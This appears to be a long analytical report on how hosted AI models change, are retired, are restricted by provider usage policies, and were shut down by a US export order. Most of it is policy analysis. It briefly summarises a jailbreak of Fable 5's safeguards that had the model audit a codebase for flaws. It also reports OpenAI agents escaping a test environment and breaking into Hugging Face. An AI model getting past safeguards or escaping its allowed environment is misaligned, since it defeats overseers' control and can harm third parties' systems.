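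Pinning a dated model version seems to work well in some cases. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) repeated 164 programming tasks on a dated version of GPT-5.4 three or four months later and got the same result on 160 of them. The four differences are few enough that they could be due to chance.

Other pinned models have behaved differently over time. Facchini asked models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In September 2025, a dated version of GPT-4.1 invested more when the founder had attended an elite university. A year later, with identical prompts, this difference was about one-fifth smaller. Facchini did not record which model the server reported using in 2025, and cannot identify the cause of the change.

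Anthropic says in its documentation that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a pinned Claude model began refusing two questions about veterinary cases, and one of the model's measured biases halved while a related one stayed the same. The study concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers cannot pin the software that serves the model.

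In the most dramatic but least certain case, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that was strong in eight runs on a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and absent from all eight repeats in June. The paper calls an unannounced model update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the serving software could also have caused the difference.

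Pinning also ends when the provider retires the model. Facchini examined six firms' policies and contracts and found notice periods of zero to six months, set out in documents the providers can edit. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider had given less notice than it promised. Of the four models in the September 2025 test, two had been shut down within a year, and a third was no longer available through the service used to test it.

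Some rules depend on a model staying the same for longer than those notice periods. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and accepts the result for up to a year. A provider can replace the model behind a tool well before the year ends, leaving the employer with a valid audit of a model it no longer uses.

### Testing a host against the published weights

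Customers of a firm that hosts open weights can check its answers against the original, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of answers come from the same source. It works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the opening words of Wikipedia articles.
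2. Collect about ten answers to each from the published weights and ten from the host.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate the difference, *D*, between the two sets:

*D* = average match within the original's answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

5. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times, recalculating *D* each time, to see how large it gets by chance.
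6. Flag the host if the real *D* is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones.

Suppose two answers from the original model match in 12 places on average, and so do two answers from the host, but an answer from the original and one from the host match in only 9. Then *D* is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If the host runs the same model in the same way, all three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero.

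In simulations, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular host) at nine companies in summer 2024, with each audit costing less than a dollar. They flagged 11 endpoints whose answers differed from those of Meta's published Llama weights. One of Perplexity's models differed from the original about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the output. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, which passed every test. He says he did not share the results with the company before publication.

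A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. The host may have compressed the model, but it may also have added a harmless instruction or used a different randomness setting. The test also requires a copy of the original weights, so customers of a closed model can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

A dishonest host could send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such partial substitution. But honest hosts also use different settings, often without documenting them, so a test that counts every difference as cheating will wrongly flag many of them.

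Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *API-TAIL*, a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. They measured how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusted for differences that affect all the answers together, and counted the answers that still looked very unlikely. They flagged the host if that count was higher than honest settings would produce.

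On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the researchers allowed the earlier tests the same range of honest settings, those tests detected none of the substitutions at that rate.

Even the new test almost never detected the previous release of the same model when the developer's own platform served it as a substitute. On longer answers, the test caught the older release at most 7% of the time, even when that release had answered a quarter of the requests. A customer might not notice the substitution either, but would still be paying for a newer model than they received. These results come from the test's own designers and cover only two advertised models.

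Monitoring for changes over time costs much less. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first tokens and looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The hosts Lambda and Nebius declined to give details of suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

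This complicates the view that open weights protect users from drift. Open weights protect people who run the models themselves or check their host, while everyone else depends on the host being careful. OpenAI's clean record counts in its favour, but testing with a one-letter prompt would probably miss a new filter on medical questions and could miss a change that affects only the later part of an answer. Facchini's result for GPT-4.1 may reflect such a change, or one that happened after the tracking ended.

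Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter supplied these probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, so that a small change to the model changes which one it returns. The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year, so cost does not explain why so few customers monitor their models.

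None of these methods can show what changed or why. Cryptographic proof of which model ran would be stronger evidence, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

### GPT-4o

GPT-4o, long ChatGPT's main model, went through most of these changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. After users posted examples, the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some testers had thought the updated model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results looked good.

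Hosting let OpenAI correct the fault for everyone within days, but it had also exposed everyone to the fault at once, including people who were happy with the previous version and had no way to keep it.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. It brought the model back for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to a new model. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though at ChatGPT's size that was hundreds of thousands of people.

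Quartz (2026) reports that some users petitioned to bring the model back, and that some called it a best friend or a mirror of themselves. The petitions show that some people felt strongly, but not how many. Quartz attributes the attachment partly to the model's habit of validating users' choices, which resembles the fault that OpenAI had rolled back in April 2025. A provider may therefore have good reason to remove a trait that its users want to keep. Still, these users were adults who knew what they liked, and OpenAI alone made the decision.

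OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o would remain available through the API, so a determined user could still reach it through other software. Business customers got better terms than individuals, as OpenAI let organisations turn on older models for a limited period. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before removing o3 from ChatGPT, but only 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. People could continue their old GPT-4.5 chats, but GPT-5.5 would write the replies.

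Replacing a model can change the answers users get by more than ordinary drift does. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports scores that several chatbots gave the same items every day in the weeks before the American midterm elections. For four of the model settings, scores of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while scores differed from other models' on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Election news may account for some of the drift, because the chatbots could search the web.

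### Results nobody can repeat

When a hosted model disappears, nobody can repeat an experiment that used it. Facchini could rerun only one of the four 2025 tests on the same model and had to use the providers' newer models for the other three. The newer models showed the same preference for elite universities, but to a different degree.

Some published results may not have come from the model they name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5, and found 187 research papers that had used them. Many of the researchers who used these resellers worked in places such as China, where OpenAI does not sell access. Of 24 endpoints tested at three resellers, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API but about 37% through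 the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check is evidence, but not proof, that a reseller swapped the model, and that it does not show intent to deceive. Four of the 17 services have since shut down, so readers of papers that relied on them may never learn which model produced the results. Regional restrictions on official access helped create this market, so part of the damage to research stems from the providers' terms or the laws behind them.

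### Whether providers should keep old models

Providers have good reasons to change models. Customers who stay on an old version may keep its faults and its vulnerability to jailbreaks, and old models cost money to maintain. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number.

The hardware for one little-used model need not be expensive. At $2 an hour each, the seven cards needed to hold a trillion-parameter model would cost about $123,000 a year. That pays for a single copy with little capacity to serve users, and engineers would still have to adapt the old model to new servers and safeguards. But a large provider could afford these costs for a model with thousands of paying users, so retiring one is partly a choice about where to use staff and processors.

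The safety argument also applies to only some changes. An urgent fix may have to reach every user immediately, but a new writing style can wait until users have tested it. A provider could keep pinned versions available for a fixed period, apply emergency filters to them, and publish a record of each change. Facchini proposes labelling every answer with the model version that produced it and requiring a new audit whenever the model changes. Without such a record, the adviser cannot tell whether her own instructions or a change by the provider made a letter worse.

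In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep a report. Its reasons include the possible welfare of the models and the disadvantages of retirement for users and researchers. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

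Preserving the weights lets Anthropic reopen a retired model, for a historian or a court case for instance, but does not entitle anyone to use it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models public again "at some point", and tells customers to move to newer ones in the meantime. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promise as going further than anything he had seen from other laboratories, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using the old models.

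The weights alone may not bring back the model that people remember, because its behaviour also depended on system instructions, filters and serving software, which Anthropic would also need to keep. The only promised copy stays with Anthropic, so the company can still revoke access. If it closed, its users would have no copy.

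## Usage policies and account cut-offs as private rule-making

A provider can refuse to serve one customer, or refuse one kind of request from all customers, under rules it writes itself. Providers say they need this power to stop abuse. Critics suspect them of also using it against competitors and people who criticise them. There is good evidence of the former, but much less of the latter.

### How a company's rules work

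Customers accept a provider's acceptable use policy when they sign up. Klyman (2024) writes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that developers alone decide what goes into these policies and rarely explain how they enforce them. An AI company writes the rules, enforces them and hears disputes, whereas a democracy would divide these jobs among a parliament, the police and the courts.

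Suppose a client sends a tax adviser a long description of a fraud he has suffered, and she pastes it into a chat app. If a filter mistakes the description for a plan to commit fraud, the model may refuse to help, or the company may warn her, suspend her or close her account. She can then appeal, usually through a form, but the same company decides the appeal. After that, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) send disputes with individual customers to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms.

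The rules also give the company wide discretion. All 30 policies that Klyman studied forbid illegal content, and most forbid content that interferes with the developer's operations. A customer cannot easily tell in advance what a clause like that covers.

### What providers forbid

Klyman read the 30 policies line by line in spring 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them and OpenAI 46, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had only six. A ban on misinformation was among the most common, adopted by 26 developers. Only 21 explicitly mentioned harm to children, which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers worry more about politics and reputation than about harm or legal liability. That may be too harsh, because a general ban on illegal content already covers child abuse material.

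In 2024, sixteen developers forbade customers to build a competing service with their models, and another six forbade them to train other models on the answers. Only seven explicitly banned uses related to weapons, seven banned surveillance, and nine banned political uses such as campaigning. Rules protecting the developer from competition were therefore about three times as common as explicit bans on weapons-related uses.

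Some of these policies have changed since. The table uses Klyman's findings for Google and Amazon, and for OpenAI's rules on politics and competition. OpenAI's rule on weapons comes from its *Usage policies* (2025), which its *Usage policies* (2026) replaced on 20 November 2026. Its rules on surveillance come from a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. For Anthropic, the table uses the company's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), with ConductAtlas as the source on competition. The source on politics is BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), a summary of a news report.

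| Provider | Politics | Weapons | Surveillance | Competing products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025–26) | No deception, disruption of democratic processes, or targeting of voters | No design or use of weapons | No domestic surveillance | No training other models on Claude's answers without permission |
| OpenAI (2024–25) | No campaigning or lobbying | No developing, buying or using weapons | No face databases without consent, no live biometric identification in public | No competing service |
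| Google (2024) | No explicit ban on campaigning | No explicit ban | No tracking people without their consent | No competing service |
| Amazon (2024) | No explicit ban on campaigning | Banned | Some kinds banned | No competing service |

Anthropic narrowed its rule on politics in September 2025. A council candidate can now presumably ask Claude for help with an honest leaflet, but not with choosing which voters to send it to. OpenAI has also loosened its rules on military use. Klyman notes that in January 2024 the company reportedly deleted a line forbidding "military and warfare" uses so that it could work with armed forces.

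Large customers can negotiate their own rules. Anthropic says it may write contracts that tailor its usage limits to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Its example is allowing a few selected agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, while still banning weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance. Such negotiations can break down, as Anthropic's did with the Pentagon.

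A company's policy can also include a government's rules. Baidu and DeepSeek forbid users from generating content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state. Klyman traces this wording to Chinese safety requirements for generative AI.

### Use limits on open weights

Twelve of the 30 developers published the weights of their main model but still restricted how it could be used. They prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for the closed developers. Klyman suggests that one reason may be that a developer loses little by banning a use if it can't enforce the ban.

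Usage policies are hard to enforce against people who host a model themselves. The developer cannot monitor their copies, so it rarely learns of a violation. Even when it does, its licence may not be enforceable, because it is a copyright licence and lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. The violator may also have got the model from someone other than the developer. Klyman cites a legal argument that the developer cannot sue such users, and that those who pass the model on have no duty to enforce the developer's rules.

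Companies will probably comply with use limits on open weights, because their lawyers dislike the risk. These limits therefore restrain a bank that wants to use the model for credit decisions more than they restrain a fraudster. A developer can also choose a licence with no use limits, such as the MIT licence on GLM 5.2.

Firms that host other developers' models could enforce those developers' usage policies, but the policies differ a lot. In 2024 Amazon's cloud offered models from seven developers. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six policies on less than 60% of Klyman's 127 categories, and cloud companies showed little sign of having built tools to enforce each policy separately.

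### Cutting off a rival's product

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it had been selling to Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI never completed the purchase, but Windsurf's customers had already lost access.

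OpenAI threatened something similar a year later. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX finished buying the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the rival model Grok. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

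OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI trained its own models on OpenAI's answers, a practice called distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). These are better grounds than dislike of a competitor, but the rule against distillation exists to protect OpenAI from competitors, so in this case enforcing the terms was nearly the same as holding back a rival. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's own terms are similar.

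Cursor's users could still have used OpenAI's models in several ways. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that they could enter their own OpenAI API key, which would work for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete, background agents or the command-line tool. They would have had to pay for API use separately, since a ChatGPT subscription includes no API credit. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor or, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, access the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Many would hardly have noticed the change, because OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity for Claude.

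OpenAI extended the access on 12 November instead of ending it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement covering all its GPT-6 models, including Astra, its most capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement adds stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their answers, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI has said little about what the protections are.

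If the protections are real, OpenAI's worry about compliance was probably sincere, and it used the threat to get a safer contract. A TechCrunch report, summarised in Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, suggests commercial motives. OpenAI wanted revenue before its stock market listing, and SpaceX would like to rent data centres to OpenAI. This is unconfirmed, and both explanations could be true.

Anthropic also behaved differently in the two cases. It cut off a coding tool that a rival was about to buy, then offered more capacity to one that a rival's parent company had already bought. TechCrunch reported that by 2026 Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, though that may have had nothing to do with its decision. A developer who had read both companies' usage policies closely could not have predicted any of these outcomes.

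### Cutting off customers because of their owners

Anthropic already refused to sell in some countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever it is located, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those countries. A design studio in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Chinese firm would lose access to Claude even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. If the firm owned 40%, the studio would generally keep its access.

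Anthropic argued that the Chinese government can compel companies to hand over data, and that Chinese firms could use subsidiaries abroad to distil Claude. One of its executives told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which suggests the company took the security argument seriously. The rule also disadvantages some of its strongest competitors.

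Most rules in a usage policy concern conduct, so a customer can comply by behaving well, but good behavior would not get the Singapore studio access. As far as is publicly known, no American law required Anthropic to exclude the studio, so a private company had in effect adopted its own foreign policy. Someone in the studio's position has no vote in the United States and no say at Anthropic.

### Mistaken bans and the appeals that correct them

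Automated enforcement produces mistakes, and some affect a whole workplace. The company Belo reportedly lost 60 or more accounts for about 15 hours because of a false positive. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* warns that a firm can lose access to Claude across its whole organisation, and that some suspensions come without advance notice.

Anthropic publishes totals every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last column shows the share of appeals that succeeded.

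| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. The higher success rate may mean that Anthropic started banning people on weaker evidence or that it got better at admitting mistakes. Many of the 11.4 million banned accounts were probably spam or duplicates. The totals are not broken down by reason, so it is unclear how many people lost access for asking prohibited questions and how many for living in a country where the service is not allowed.

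The number of wrongful bans is also uncertain. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or about 0.4% of all bans. If people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the figure would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably much closer to 42,000, because spammers have little reason to appeal. But that count leaves out innocent users who saw no point in appealing and those whose appeals Anthropic wrongly rejected.

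No AI Lockout, a campaign by users, complains that people without a public following may submit a form and hear nothing back, while a post that attracts attention can prompt a company to review its decision. Anthropic could address this by publishing how long appeals take, since its totals count a ban lifted after 15 hours the same as one lifted after three months. An outside reviewer could also examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. If 20 out of 2,000 turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would be around 1%, or more than 100,000 wrongly banned accounts in half a year.

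### When a contract term becomes public policy

Providers have a strong general defence of these powers. Businesses normally choose their customers. A company that could not close accounts quickly would end up serving fraudsters, and explaining every filter would teach them how to get round it. Firms also understandably object to selling a model to someone who wants to copy it. And because policies differ so much, customers who dislike one company's rules can often find another whose rules suit them better.

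The reply is that a contract term works differently when the company is very large. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, more than the population of any country except India and China, so OpenAI's ban on using it for lobbying reaches more people than almost any national law on lobbying. Michael Truell, who runs Cursor, made a related complaint when OpenAI gave notice, saying his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", roughly what people expect of an electricity supplier.

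Whether the other providers have the same rule matters more than size. A law binds people who cannot easily leave, but Truell's own company already sent 95% of its traffic to other models.

In 2024, only nine of the 30 developers Klyman studied banned political campaigning, so a campaigner whom OpenAI turned away could use Google's models. But 22 of the 30 had some restriction on competition. Someone who wants to use the best hosted models to build an alternative to them will therefore meet much the same refusal at one company after another, even though their success would do the most to give everyone else another option. No-compete clauses have the clearest effect of any part of these policies on who holds power, but they get less attention than the rules on weapons or speech.

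These clauses have limited effect. Musk's admission shows that a well-funded competitor can break such a clause for some time. Mistral and seven other developers in Klyman's study had no explicit rule of this kind, and nobody needs a provider's permission to build on a model with an MIT licence. The clauses probably matter most for small firms that need answers from the very best models and are too cautious to break the rules.

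Legal safeguards such as notice, stated reasons and an outside appeal would help with mistakes like Belo's. They would do less about the no-compete clauses, because a fair hearing would only confirm that the customer had broken the rule.

### Secretly worse service

A provider could also give someone worse answers without telling them, which is harder to notice than a ban. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when a less capable model answered customers who used Claude Fable 5 for certain work on building advanced AI. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document.

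Researchers noticed the passage and objected. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that a laboratory that wants to slow AI development should stop using its own best model for that work and give everyone else access. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the switch visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its ban on building competing systems, which it called standard in the industry. It also said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips, and added that the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work was unaffected.

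Anthropic chose these requests by topic, not by sender, so this is not evidence that it punishes critics. No public evidence shows that any provider has secretly given worse answers to journalists, campaigners or researchers because of what they had said about it. But after this episode, the worry can no longer be dismissed on the grounds that a serious company would never secretly degrade a paid service. The episode also shows how quickly publicity can work, at least when the people affected are well-known researchers who read safety documents.

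Researchers could test whether a provider discriminates against its critics by recruiting a few hundred people who have publicly criticised it and pairing each with a similar customer who has not. Both would send the same questions at the same moment, with memory of past conversations switched off. If the provider treats both groups alike, the critics' answers should be no worse on average than chance would explain. The test would probably not detect a provider that degraded only one answer in a thousand.

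Researchers who run the test could also lose their accounts before they finish if they include questions designed to provoke refusals. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its usage policy.

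## Governments acting on AI users through providers

Providers write their own usage policies, but they also have to obey governments. A government with authority over a provider can restrict all of that provider's users at once without knowing who they are. In June 2026, the US government used a single letter to cut off every user's access to Anthropic's best public model.

### Closing a hub or watching it

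The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Worldwide networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut people off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT records after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after pressure from the US government and an order from the European Union.

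Hosted AI has similar hubs. A tax adviser in Lyon can switch between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but American companies run all three, so a single US government order could cover them all. Hubs also make it much easier for a government to stop people from using a program. If a million people ran it on their own computers, the government would have to find them or scare them into stopping, whereas a provider can cut them all off by changing a setting.

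Governments were already using providers to watch people, as the rising number of requests for chat records shows, but using them to close a model was new. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the June order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

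Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks, among other things. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to fewer customers.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

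Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that people register with an email address and are not asked their nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved this, because people can disguise their location and the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer working in San Francisco. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

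The order covered foreigners from every country, and the shutdown also took the models away from Americans, whom the order did not restrict. It is therefore wrong to describe this as Washington cutting off Europe, as people sometimes do. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, stress that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, but a bank in Ohio lost the same model on the same night.

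Some customers may have relied on Fable 5 without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig warned that a firm whose software automatically used the newest model might lose part of its sales or coding system, even though it had never chosen Fable 5.

The government restored access in stages. In the last full week of June, it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

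The promise to report malicious activity connects Farrell and Newman's two effects. The government closed the hub, then reopened it after the company agreed to pass on information about its users. How much the company passes on depends on what counts as malicious.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's stated reason for the export control was a jailbreak of Fable 5. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to get past the safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort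 after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The method had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, testers including the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them universally.

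Outsiders could check part of this by giving the same code to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the models that Anthropic named. If GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, the order kept little from attackers, although officials might still reasonably have feared what else the method could unlock. Anthropic had also helped make the government's case by calling the first Mythos model too dangerous to release broadly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

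The jailbreak may not have been the real reason. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) mentions two other explanations. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. The other is that the administration was pursuing an older quarrel with Anthropic over military use. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

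Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. This is consistent with a quarrel, but also with a worry specific to Mythos. Users lost access to the model without learning which explanation was true.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law covers information as well as goods, so it can apply to a file of model weights. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

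It is hard to say what Anthropic exports when someone in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question. The weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who can access them. The answer leaves the country, and instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But most answers contain no such material, so banning all of them makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot stop the dangerous ones.

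The government could also argue that providing access is itself an export. Rozenshtein writes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. For that reason, in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access.

The bill had not become law by November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department had advised in earlier guidance that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Yet on 15 November it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain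 other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that scores about 15,800. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether Congress has authorised everything in the rule.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed a Biden-era control on some model weights. The written regulations therefore no longer single out model weights, but the government can still send a provider another letter. The controls on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether the first letter was lawful.

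### Requests and reviews before release

A government can sometimes restrict access to a model just by asking the provider. Sobhan reports that in late June OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the public launch at the government's request. Altman wrote that this was not quite the process OpenAI considered optimal. The government had just taken a competitor's best product off the market, so OpenAI had reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Because it was a request, customers waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge.

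Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review, in which developers can offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to the R Street Institute, the administration had planned a 90-day review until companies objected, and the final order rules out mandatory licensing. The institute argues that the Fable letter imposed compulsory approval anyway, with less process than the voluntary scheme. Officials said they had finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August, but had not published it by 6 August, when *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) appeared.

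That article supports the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill would require frontier AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an imminent or catastrophic emergency. The article's main example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Providers can already switch off the models they host, so who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds, matters more to users than the technical requirement. Unless the law exempted open weights, a developer might have to withhold its weights to comply.

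China put its controls into general rules. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Providers must also act against users who break the law through the service and report them to the authorities. So the state can close a service and learn about the people who use it. A Chinese company can read its duties in advance, which Anthropic could not do in June. But the published criteria include upholding "core socialist values", so knowing the rules does little to help users whose opinions they forbid.

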